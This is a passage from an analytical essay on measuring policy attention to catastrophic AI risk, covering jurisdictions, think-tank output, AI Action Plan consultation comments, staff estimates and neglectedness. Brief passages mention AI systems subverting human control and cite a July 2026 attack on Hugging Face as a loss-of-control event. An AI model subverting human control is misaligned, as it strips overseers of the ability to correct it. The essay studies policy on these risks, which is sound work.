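| China | 6% of the inherent risks in Framework 3.0 | agent policy issued, mandatory standard in draft | China AI Safety and Development Association |

Measured by text alone, China and the United States seem to give catastrophic risk a slightly larger share of attention than the EU does. But the percentages are shares of different things (entries in a list, documents and articles), so the ranking means very little. Using China's five principles instead of its 17 inherent risks would more than triple China's figure, and using the EU's code of practice would give the EU by far the largest share.

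Binding obligations give a clearer ranking, with the EU first and the United Kingdom last. The EU's few articles on catastrophic risk apply to any company that offers a sufficiently advanced model there, and the Commission can impose fines. The United States has comparable duties only in some states. China is harder to place because its regulators can delay a product without a law that names the risk. In 2023, companies held back chatbots for months while officials finished the rules for generative AI.

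Britain is well ahead of the United States on funding. Its institute had £66 million a year (about $85 million), while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. The British institute's budget was roughly eight times as large, even though Britain's economy is about an eighth of the size. This comparison leaves out work by defence and intelligence agencies, which may be considerable in the United States, and there is no similar public figure for the Chinese association. Comparing staff numbers could also mislead, because an association of existing research centres may have many contributors but hardly any employees of its own.

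Binding duties are the best of these measures for finding out what developers must do, while budgets and staff are better for finding out which government can test a frontier model itself. Text shares are most useful within one jurisdiction, where the documents are similar enough to compare from year to year.

### Texts in languages other than English

Studies that cover several countries still rely heavily on English texts. AGORA is mostly American, and Faveri and Bhasin left out many strategies that weren't in English. Franklin wanted geographic diversity, but the post names seven of its 21 instruments and none of the seven is Chinese, although China signed the Bletchley Declaration. AIR 2024 is an exception, since five of its eight government policies are Chinese, but the researchers cite English translations for at least three of the five.

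A dataset may include a Chinese text but code it less reliably than an American one. AGORA includes TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* and gives it ten risk-factor tags, but marks the tags as awaiting review by a second editor.

Missing texts make China's total attention to catastrophic risk look smaller than it is, but they could make its share look either larger or smaller, because translators don't choose documents at random. Foreign readers want to know China's views on losing control of AI, and Framework 3.0 comes with an official English version, while many provincial policies and routine technical standards never get one. Suppose that 6 of 100 Chinese AI documents address loss of control, and that English versions exist for 5 of those 6 but only 15 of the other 94. A researcher working in English would find that 5 of 20 documents, or 25%, address loss of control, when the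 true share is 6%.

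## Think-tank output, public comments and policy staff

Governments get much of their material on AI policy from outside. Think tanks write reports, companies and citizens answer consultations, and a growing number of people do this work full-time. Laws can be counted from an official list, but anyone counting reports or staff has to decide which organisations to include, and that decision can determine the result.

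### Counting think-tank reports

A count of think-tank work begins with a list of organisations and a period, such as a calendar year. The researcher downloads everything each organisation published on AI in that period and codes each item by the risks it addresses, using a codebook like those for bills. The codebook also needs a rule for spin-offs, because a think tank may follow an 80-page report with a blog post, an op-ed and a podcast on the same findings, and including all four would count the same research four times.

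The choice of organisations can affect the measured share more than the coding rules do. Suppose twenty general think tanks each publish 20 items on AI in a year, and 16 of the 400 meet the middle definition of catastrophic risk. Another researcher adds five institutes that specialise in catastrophic risk. These also publish 20 items each, and 80 of their 100 qualify. The table gives invented figures for all three definitions.

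| Definition | Twenty general think tanks | With five specialist institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8 of 400 (2%) | 58 of 500 (12%) |
| Middle | 16 of 400 (4%) | 96 of 500 (19%) |
| Wide | 48 of 400 (12%) | 143 of 500 (29%) |

Switching from the narrow to the wide definition raises the general think tanks' share by 10 percentage points. Adding the five institutes raises the middle share by 15 points with no change in the coding.

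Both lists are reasonable. The general think tanks show how far the subject has spread beyond specialists, and the longer list shows how much research policymakers can draw on. Publishing the two groups' shares separately is best, because readers can then combine them as they like. Researchers can also use a list compiled for another purpose, such as the think tanks that answered a government consultation, which makes it harder to pick organisations that give a convenient answer.

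Weighting can matter just as much. For example, a general think tank might publish 90 three-page commentaries with 5,000 readers each, 2 of them on catastrophic risk. A specialist institute might publish 10 sixty-page reports with 1,000 readers each, 8 of them on catastrophic risk.

| What gets equal weight | Share on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|
| Each organisation | 41% |
| Each item | 10% |
| Each page | 56% |
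| Each reader of an item | 4% |

Counting items is the best default because anyone can check the count. Readership comes closest to measuring influence, but the figures usually have to come from the think tanks themselves and don't distinguish a minister's adviser from a student.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), itself a think tank, compared think tanks with other organisations in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). It sorted the organisations that answered a US government consultation into ten types and found that think tanks tended to focus on security and export controls more than the others did. The sample contains only think tanks that chose to respond. The finding describes their emphasis relative to companies and universities, not the share of their work that concerns catastrophic risk.

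### Responses to the AI Action Plan request

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public which actions the Trump administration's AI Action Plan should prioritise. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates research on information technology, helped run the consultation and published 10,068 responses.

IFP used AI to extract recommendations from the responses and put them in a searchable database. IFP attributes 9,313 of the responses, about 93%, to individuals. That leaves 755, the same as the number of organisational comments in IAPP's separate analysis, *AI in every home*. IFP took its recommendations from only 721 organisational submissions, the ones it thought most likely to contain substantive ideas.

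IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from those 721 submissions and tagged each with one or more of 20 topics. The table shows the eight topics whose recommendations IFP describes in detail.

| Topic | Recommendations | Share of 4,784 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 23.6% |
| Security | 721 | 15.1% |
| Talent and education | 662 | 13.8% |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 12.6% |
| Government procurement | 476 | 9.9% |
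| Basic science | 462 | 9.7% |
| Export controls | 194 | 4.1% |
| Open source | 156 | 3.3% |

(The number 721 appears both for the submissions and for the security recommendations. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

"Security" and "evidence of risks" are the topics closest to catastrophic risk. Because a recommendation can have both tags, between 15% and 28% of the recommendations have at least one, which is roughly the share under the wide definition. The security topic includes protecting frontier model weights from theft, but also using AI to find software vulnerabilities. "Evidence of risks" includes tests that frontier developers would have to run, but also a system for reporting malfunctions of any size.

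The share under the middle definition is probably lower, though some relevant proposals may have other tags. For example, a recommendation to keep advanced chips from a hostile state could be about catastrophic misuse but be tagged only as export controls.

IFP also recorded which office each recommendation was addressed to. Of the recommendations that named one, about 6% named the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or 8% counting the AI Safety Institute within it. So roughly 2% were addressed to the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models. That is a poor estimate of the share devoted to catastrophic risk, since the institute had other work and many proposals for testing may have named no office.

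Another language model might have produced different topics from IFP's comments. It might have merged "evidence of risks" with "standards and regulation", for example, and then there would be no 12.6% figure. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models sort 1,260 public comments on a US food-assistance rule. All four identified whether a comment supported the rule with 93% to 96% accuracy on average, but the average number of themes they produced ranged from 137 to 237, depending on the model. The deep disagreements about themes disappeared when the researchers supplied 17 fixed categories, though they interpret this as suppressing the disagreement, not resolving it.

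### Six worldviews

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) classified whole comments instead of recommendations, and included comments from individuals. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was given six worldviews and told to choose the two that best fitted each comment. One of the six, "Safety Advocate", comes close to a category for catastrophic risk. The prompt defines it as giving priority to minimising "long-term and catastrophic risks from advanced AI".

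In a preliminary test, Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 99% of the institution types but only about 85% of the worldviews. The researchers then refined the prompt and used Gemini because it was much cheaper. After the run, they corrected a few errors by hand. For example, Gemini had attributed a Microsoft engineer's comment to Microsoft.

The final dataset has 9,583 comments and 18,703 worldview labels. Anyone can download the labels and calculate the share of Safety Advocates, but this may differ from the share of comments that address catastrophic risk. With two labels per comment, the model must drop a concern that ranks third. In their own close reading, for example, Carvão and colleagues place Meta in three camps: accelerationists, supporters of open AI and national security hawks.

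The prompt also gives national security priority in some overlapping cases. It instructs the model to label comments that emphasise American leadership in international competition "National Security Hawk", and not to label them "Responsible AI Advocate" just because they mention governing risks. If a company wanted to test whether models can help with bioweapons, and justified this by the race with China, its comment could be labelled only "National Security Hawk". Coding that allowed any number of labels would record both the bioweapons concern and the concern about competition.

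Some texts may get the safety label without being about catastrophe. In the close reading, Carvão and colleagues call both Intel and Anthropic Safety Advocates. The Intel proposals they cite concern secure hardware, the origin of digital content and privacy. Anthropic wanted mandatory testing of models if evidence showed that they posed critical national security risks. Only Anthropic's proposal clearly fits the middle definition.

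### Individuals and organisations

A share of all 10,068 responses would mostly reflect individuals, who submitted 9,313 of them. According to IFP, about 95% of the individual submissions related to AI and copyright, many focusing on artists. If, for example, 75 of the 755 organisations (10%) and 93 of the individuals (1%) had raised catastrophic risk, the overall share would be 1.7%. If twice as many organisations had raised it, the share would be only 2.4%.

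The group that Carvão and colleagues call civil society has the same problem. Its 9,318 comments include some from charities, universities, trade associations and the bank JPMorgan Chase, but at least about 95% are from individuals. This estimate assumes that all 485 comments the researchers discarded from the full set for lacking policy content came from individuals. The group's average is therefore a poor guide to what civil society organisations want.

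The two teams also defined a substantive comment very differently. IFP considered over 90% of the individual submissions, more than 8,000 comments, extremely short and non-substantive. The Harvard team's rule kept nearly all of them. A one-line demand to stop AI companies from using artists' work has too little detail to supply a policy idea, but it is good evidence of what its author cares about.

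In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) analysed the groups separately. Using topic modelling, in which a program finds words that tend to occur together, they found that individuals were strongly concerned with AI's effects on life, while other groups were more concerned with developing AI. They conclude that the final Action Plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns, including security. Neither result isolates concern about catastrophic risk, because a topic about AI's effects on life could include both fears of extinction and complaints about lost commissions.

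IAPP's reading of the organisational comments has a similar limit. IAPP found many calls for guardrails on "high-risk" uses of AI, but "high-risk" here has roughly the same meaning as in the EU AI Act, which covers more than catastrophes.

People choose whether to answer a consultation, so the copyright comments don't show that 1% or 2% of Americans worry about catastrophe. Artists had a concrete grievance and a good reason to write. Imbue, an AI company, found a similar pattern in individuals' comments on an earlier Commerce Department request about AI accountability. Those comments raised intellectual property and personal finances most often, and concerns such as deepfakes and aligning AI with human values much less. Imbue points out that economic complaints were to be expected in comments to a department responsible for commerce.

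The mix of respondents also depends on how a government runs its consultation. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares AI consultations in three countries and attributes the large differences in who responded partly to outreach and design. In Australia, individuals sent only 36% of the responses. Comparing the overall Australian and American shares would therefore largely mean comparing organisations in Australia with artists in the United States.

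A small team could fill the gap in these analyses. If an organisational comment takes 20 minutes to read and code, one person could code all 755 in about six weeks. A random sample of 500 individual comments would take a few more days, since most are very short. The team should publish the organisational and individual shares side by side, without combining them.

### Estimates of governance staff

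*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, is the most detailed public estimate of staff. The estimate is about 500 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) in non-technical AI safety work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy, and about 600 in technical work.

The non-technical figure is a sum of guesses. The author listed organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn and publications, and made "an intuitive guess" for each. The table in the post lists 45 organisations with 489 FTEs, while the text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs. Of the 45 guesses in the table, 29 are multiples of five, about three times as many as would be likely if they were exact counts.

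The number of these people who work on policy depends on the definition of policy. The 16 organisations in the governance category have 223 FTEs, less than half the total. The other organisations include forecasters, research centres, a grant-making foundation and advocacy groups such as PauseAI.

The government bodies have a total of 95 FTEs: 50 at the EU AI Office, 25 at Britain's AI Security Institute, 10 at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and 10 at the China AI Safety and Development Association. The British institute has another 50 on the technical list, bringing its total to 75. Its reported budget of £66 million a year works out to £880,000 per FTE. Some of that money pays for computing and outside research, but the staff figure still looks too low.

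The list overcounts some organisations and omits others. It has 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but one of the centre's researchers suggested that maybe a quarter of its work was relevant to governing very advanced AI, which would reduce the count to about 6. The list includes governance staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic. It also omits IFP and people in ministries and parliaments who spend part of their time on the subject.

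The growth figures are even less reliable. The same author's 2022 estimate was 100 non-technical FTEs, but much of the apparent fivefold rise in three years comes from a longer list of organisations. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 FTEs on the new list. If they had been their present size then, the field would have grown by only two thirds. Many were probably smaller, so the true growth was probably faster than that.

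*What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, a forum discussion, traces the widely quoted total of 400 to the 2022 post, which gave 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. It updates that total to about 580 by assuming growth of 28% a year for a year and a half. The 28% came from a model of technical researchers alone, so applying it to governance staff was a further guess.

| Figure | What it covers | Kind of figure |
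|---|---|---|
| over 300 | researchers with an "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar, 2025 | count |
| 489 or about 500 | FTEs in non-technical AI safety, 2025 | sum of guesses |
| about 580 | everyone in AI safety, early 2024 | extrapolation from guesses |
| "several thousand people" | everyone working on major AI risks | rough estimate, quoted second-hand |

The last figure is from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, as quoted by the online wiki *Safety Research & Resources*. The figure includes researchers at large AI companies and universities and isn't limited to policy, so it doesn't contradict the 500.

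### What to divide by

Calculating a share also requires the total number of people working on AI policy, and these estimates don't support a defensible worldwide figure. The Google Scholar tag provides the only actual count, but it can't be the denominator because researchers choose their own tags and most lobbyists and officials have no reason to keep a profile. Using it would give catastrophic risk a share of 167% (500 divided by 300).

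Guessing how many people work on AI policy doesn't help much, because the total depends on who is counted. If 500 people work on catastrophic risk, their share is 10% if the total is 5,000 and 2% if it is 25,000. Counting every corporate compliance officer and every civil servant who writes rules for chatbots could easily justify a total of 25,000, while counting only people with "AI policy" in their job titles might not reach 5,000.

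Researchers can find a defensible denominator by studying a smaller group. They could count everyone who works on AI in one ministry, in a parliament's research service, or at a fixed list of think tanks, and ask each person how they divide their time. The results would cover fewer people, but the numerator and denominator would describe the same group.

Most policy staff work on several issues, so it is better to count fractions of their time than the number of people. If five officials in a ministry work on AI policy, for example, this means adding up the share of time each one spends on catastrophic risk.

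| Official | Time on AI policy | Time on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 20% |
| C | 100% | 0% |
| D | 50% | 10% |
| E | 20% | 0% |
| Total | 3.7 FTEs | 1.3 FTEs |

The share is 1.3 divided by 3.7, or 35%. Counting everyone who does any work on catastrophic risk would give 3 out of 5, or 60%, and counting only those who work on nothing else would give 20%. The denominator also has to be in FTEs. Dividing 1.3 by five officials would give 26%, because it would count the time D and E spend on other policy areas as work on AI.

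The fractions are estimates, and people may remember an unusual project better than routine work. Asking staff for their hours in a particular recent week, and repeating the question a few times a year, would be more reliable than asking for a typical percentage. Staff would also need the definition in writing. Under the middle definition, an official who tests a model for both bioweapons risk and biased answers should record only the bioweapons testing, but without instructions might well record both.

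## Whether share or absolute attention measures neglect

If a ministry's officials spend the equivalent of 3.7 full-time jobs on AI policy, including 1.3 on catastrophic risk, that risk's share of attention is 35%. If the ministry then hired twenty people to write rules for chatbots, the share would fall to about 5%, even though officials would still spend as much time on catastrophic risk as before. Whether the risk would be more neglected depends on whether neglect means a small share of attention or a small absolute amount.

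### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Donors and job-seekers often compare problems with a framework that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving created. Importance is how much good it would do to solve a problem, tractability is how much of the problem extra work would solve, and neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the three terms so that they multiply to the good that one extra unit of work does:

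$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra unit}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{part of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{part of problem solved}}{\text{relative increase in work}} \times \frac{\text{relative increase in work}}{\text{extra unit}}$$

If $a$ units of work already go to the problem, one more is a relative increase of $1/a$, which is the third term.

The reason for including it is diminishing returns. People usually take the best opportunities first, so later work achieves less. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass immunisation of children, which is extremely effective but which governments and large foundations already pay for. It thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically. If the benefit is $B = k \log a + c$, where $k$ reflects importance and tractability, then the value of a little more work is

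$$\frac{dB}{da} = \frac{k}{a}$$

Neither this formula nor 80,000 Hours' scoring table for neglectedness includes the size of the rest of AI policy. The table uses only direct annual spending, full-time staff and active supporters. A problem with 100 full-time staff scores 8 and one with 1,000 scores 6, so the rough estimate of 500 people in non-technical AI safety work gives a score of about 6.6, however many other people work on AI policy.

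One argument for logarithmic returns is that nobody knows how hard many problems are. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* contrasts these with giving every child a laptop, where people can estimate the cost fairly well. Suppose a policy problem is equally likely to need 1 to 10, 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000 staff-years. Going from 1 staff-year to 10 adds a one-in-three chance of solving it, and adding the same chance again takes another 90 staff-years.

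Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a post for Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, argues that returns are also roughly logarithmic across an area with many different problems, and suggests that lobbying for a range of related policy changes may be an example. The number of newly approved drugs in the United States has grown roughly linearly over time while the resources spent on developing them grew exponentially, which is consistent with logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt expects higher returns than this at the very start of a field and lower ones at the end, and cites a study that found a square-root pattern in young fields. Policy on catastrophic AI risk is young, so the square root may fit it better. Doubling the work would then reduce the value of an extra unit by 29% instead of 50%, but that value would still not depend on the size of AI policy as a whole.

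### A falling share of a growing field

Suppose 10 of the 100 people in AI policy work on catastrophic risk, and a few years later 20 of 400 do. The number has doubled, but the share has fallen from 10% to 5%. The table shows this case and one in which the whole field shrinks instead.

| | At the start | After growth | After cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on catastrophic risk | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| All AI policy work | 100 | 400 | 25 |
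| Share | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Value of one more unit on catastrophic risk (start = 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

After the growth, the share of attention devoted to catastrophic risk would have halved, but the problem would be less neglected, because one more person would achieve half as much as before. The problem would be more neglected after the cuts, when one more person would achieve twice as much, even though the share would have doubled. A funder who went by the share would draw the wrong conclusion in both cases.

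The table assumes that the problem stays the same size. If the potential harm from AI systems quadrupled during the growth, one more person would achieve twice as much as at the start, because 4 × 0.5 = 2. In the framework this is a rise in importance, not neglectedness, and a funder should care about both.

The two terms also have to cover the same problem. 80,000 Hours warns that people can make a problem look more or less pressing by how they define it. Suppose 50 people work on loss of control and 200 on catastrophic risk under the middle definition. A funder who counts only the 50 but includes the harm from engineered pandemics will overestimate the value of extra work fourfold.

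### The case for shares

The formula treats work on other topics as irrelevant. This is reasonable for researchers, since hiring one to study deepfakes doesn't stop another from studying bioweapons, but less so for legislators, who have limited time for hearings and debates.

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource. Each public arena has a limited "carrying capacity", and problems compete to enter and stay in it. *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) argues that setting the public agenda is therefore a zero-sum game. A television newscast at the time had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. Poll respondents who could name as many important issues as they liked named at most four or five on average.

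Zhu tested the theory on the three issues that most worried Americans between June 1990 and April 1991: the budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. The data combined 48 weeks of front pages and evening news with 16 polls. In the model, coverage of an issue makes people who were worried about something else worry about that issue instead, and coverage of other issues draws them away again. News about the deficit shifted people's concern from the Gulf conflict to the deficit around the government shutdown in October 1990. News about the conflict shifted concern the other way after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and again as the military buildup intensified.

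By contrast, news about the deficit and the war made people more worried about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about the damage to the economy. Zhu counts four of the six relationships as competitive, but two of those four were not statistically significant. Zhu also assumes that people's concern moved only among these three issues, but calls this assumption unrealistic because the three made up only about 40% of poll answers.

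Attention to catastrophic AI risk could behave like attention to either the deficit or the recession. News about chatbots that harm children might make people less concerned about loss of control, or it might convince them that companies can't control their products. Subjects can also compete for attention within a single story. After the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, attention to the ferry's owner and attention to the government displaced each other in news and social media.

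Even if a committee's agenda is full at, say, 40 hearings a year, catastrophic risk's share of the AI policy hearings may be the wrong share to measure.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All hearings | 40 | 40 |
| Hearings on AI | 4 | 16 |
| Hearings on catastrophic AI risk | 1 | 2 |
| Share of AI hearings | 25% | 12.5% |
| Share of all hearings | 2.5% | 5% |

The 12 extra AI hearings took the place of hearings on other subjects, and catastrophic risk gained one of them. When total capacity is fixed, catastrophic risk's share of that capacity always rises and falls with the absolute amount it receives, so the choice between the two measures doesn't matter. Its share of AI hearings matters only if AI has a fixed allowance, for example if a minister gives AI one hour a week or party leaders will bring only one AI bill to a vote each session.

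Jones and Baumgartner's point that attending to an issue already gives it priority probably matters most near a decision, when institutions have to take issues one at a time. Committee staff could draft a frontier bill and ten chatbot bills at the same time, but the frontier bill could still lose floor time to the chatbot bills.

### Whether one AI risk crowds out another

Most of the evidence concerns the opposite worry, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema, argues that such talk can distract because people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it.

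Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the argument into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turns legislators towards future systems. These effects then supposedly distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. They add that investors' money could pay for work on present harms too. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.)

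Interest in existential risk surged in spring 2023, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as catastrophic risk. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and elections that year. The British AI Safety Summit is counter-evidence, since three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. But the organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

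Organisations that work on present harms also kept raising money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. But these are absolute amounts, and if funding for catastrophic risk grew even faster, such groups' share of the money fell. Critics who say that catastrophe gets too much attention therefore have to choose between share and absolute amount, just as advocates who say it gets too little do.

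Google searches show no consistent pattern. After controlling for general interest in AI, interest in existential risk had no clear association with interest in ten of 14 related topics, critics and organisations. When interest in existential risk was higher, people searched more for the Algorithmic Justice League and the linguist Emily Bender, and less for copyright and "AI ethics". This is weak evidence, because something else may have driven both kinds of search, and most searches for copyright have nothing to do with AI.

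The best evidence comes from experiments. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people for three studies in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how large their impact would be.

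The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In the second study, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

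This is good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't make the public less worried about another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the experiments to argue that worries about AI generally reinforce each other. That may be right about worry, but applying it to hearings and votes requires separate evidence, because a participant can rate both dangers a 9, while a committee has limited time to divide between them.

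The result also doesn't show whether present harms crowd out catastrophe. In Zhu's data, news about the deficit made people more worried about the recession, but news about the recession did not make them more worried about the deficit. Crowding out is also harder to detect in a larger topic. Suppose a full agenda has 100 places, 5 for catastrophic risk and 95 for other AI topics. If catastrophic risk doubled, the other topics would lose about 5% of their places, which researchers could easily miss. If the other topics instead grew by 5% by taking places from catastrophic risk, it would have almost none left.

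Hoes and Gilardi report regressions only for the existential headlines, but one group read about immediate harms and also rated existential ones. Their data are public, so anyone could test whether reading about immediate harms changed that group's worry about existential ones. A test for legislatures would need an event that suddenly fills an AI committee's calendar, such as a deepfake scandal, and similar committees that it didn't affect for comparison. The four state bills of 2026 that combined catastrophic risk with child safety suggest that attention to one subject sometimes helps the other.

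### Work that helps with several risks

The examples so far have treated every piece of work as either about catastrophic risk or irrelevant to it. An essay in TIME proposes independent audits of AI companies, arguing that audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch systems that subvert human control. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue against putting artificial general intelligence at the centre of the debate, but say they take long-term risks seriously. If the accountability they want also restrains dangerous systems, some of the work on it should count as attention to catastrophic risk.

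80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort and gives the example of ageing, where most progress probably comes from general biomedical research. A simple way to include it is to define effective attention as

$$E = d + \varphi g$$

where $d$ is direct work on catastrophic risk, $g$ is all other AI policy work, and $\varphi$ is the fraction of that other work's effort that also reduces catastrophic risk. The table applies this to two cases. In the first, direct work rises from 10 to 20 and other work from 90 to 380, as in the earlier example of growth. In the second, direct work falls from 10 to 8 while other work rises from 90 to 200.

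| $\varphi$ | Effective attention when direct work doubles | Effective attention when direct work shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 → 20 | 10 → 8 |
| 0.05 | 14.5 → 39 | 14.5 → 18 |
| 0.1 | 19 → 58 | 19 → 28 |
| 0.2 | 28 → 96 | 28 → 48 |

When direct work doubles, the problem becomes less neglected whatever the fraction $\varphi$. One more unit of direct work achieves half as much as before if $\varphi = 0$, and less than a third as much if $\varphi = 0.2$. When direct work shrinks, the problem becomes more neglected if $\varphi$ is below about 0.018 and less neglected if it is above, so people who disagree about whether 1% or 3% of general AI policy helps will reach opposite conclusions from the same counts.

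Nobody has measured $\varphi$, and it is unlikely to stay constant. Suppose the original 90 units consist of 10 on testing and audits (half of which helps), 20 on security (a fifth of which helps), and 60 on subjects like deepfakes and copyright (1% of which helps). Then $\varphi$ is about 11%. If all 290 new units went to deepfakes and copyright, $\varphi$ would fall to about 3%, and effective attention would rise from 19.6 to 32.5, compared with about 60 if $\varphi$ had stayed at 11%. This kind of growth seems realistic, since nearly half of the state laws of 2025 restricted deepfakes, by MultiState's count. The fraction could even be negative for some work, such as subsidies that speed up frontier development without making it safer.

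Anyone who uses effective attention also has to adjust tractability. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct work and allows for indirect work by assuming that doubling the direct work will solve less of the problem. Counting indirect work in only one of the two terms would distort the result.

### Why a low share may be right

80,000 Hours notes that neglect is a good sign for a funder only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons, such as voters and politicians caring too little about future generations. There are also several possible good reasons for neglect.

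The simplest reason to think a small share isn't neglect is that catastrophe is unlikely. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and didn't want them to distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Advocates can reply that a small chance of a very large harm may still deserve a lot of attention. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. But if the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected deaths fall to 0.1, and even a tiny share would be more than the risk warrants. Estimates by experts and forecasting tournaments differ far too much to settle how likely catastrophe is, and counting documents can't settle it either.

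Another objection is that regulation would be premature, because nobody yet knows what dangerous systems will look like and governments will have time to react. Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, which they call "Checkpoints for Intervention". One reply is that laws take time, as with New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. Governments also can't use a checkpoint unless they notice it, and the same Lords committee pointed to the lack of early-warning indicators. The objection is therefore stronger against detailed technical rules than against testing and incident reporting, which would help governments see when to act. Although nobody died in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, it also makes it harder to call loss of control a purely future problem.

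Hung and colleagues point out that general law may already cover the risk, but this argument is more convincing for bioweapons than for loss of control. Criminal penalties don't deter an AI system, and a company worth $100 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so the threat of lawsuits gives the company too little reason to be careful.

The last objection is that counting documents measures how much is written about catastrophic risk, not how well people are protected from it. This is a good reason not to treat the share of documents, whether low or high, as proof of how safe people are. Counting staff, money and enforcement actions would partly answer the objection, because these are closer to the resources that neglectedness is supposed to measure.

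### Which measure suits which decision

A funder who can support any cause should use absolute attention, preferably including indirect work, and should estimate it for the time when the money will be spent. If 20 people work on a problem now and 40 will when a grant begins, the grant will achieve about half as much as today's figure implies.

The share is useful to a funder whose budget is reserved for AI policy, because that funder has to compare catastrophic risk with other AI topics. In the growth example, the value of one more unit fell by 50% for catastrophic risk but by 76% for other AI work, which had grown from 90 units to 380. Extra work on catastrophic risk therefore became about twice as valuable relative to other AI work, even though it became less valuable relative to work outside AI, such as work on malaria.

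With logarithmic returns and no overlap between topics, the best share for catastrophic risk is

$$s^* = \frac{k_c}{k_c + k_o}$$

where $k_c$ and $k_o$ reflect the importance and tractability of catastrophic risk and of all other AI topics. If catastrophic risk accounts for 5% of the total, a share of 5% is right. If it accounts for 30%, a share of 5% is a sixth of what it should be. An advocate who calls a share too low therefore has to defend an estimate of $k_c$ as well as the count.

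| Decision | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| Whether to fund work on catastrophic AI risk or another cause | absolute attention, direct and indirect |
| How to divide a fixed AI policy budget | share of the work, compared with $s^*$ |
| Which hearings a committee should hold | share of all its hearings |
| Whether the law leaves a gap | binding duties and enforcement, including under general law |
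| Whether legislators' priorities have changed | share, with the absolute number beside it |
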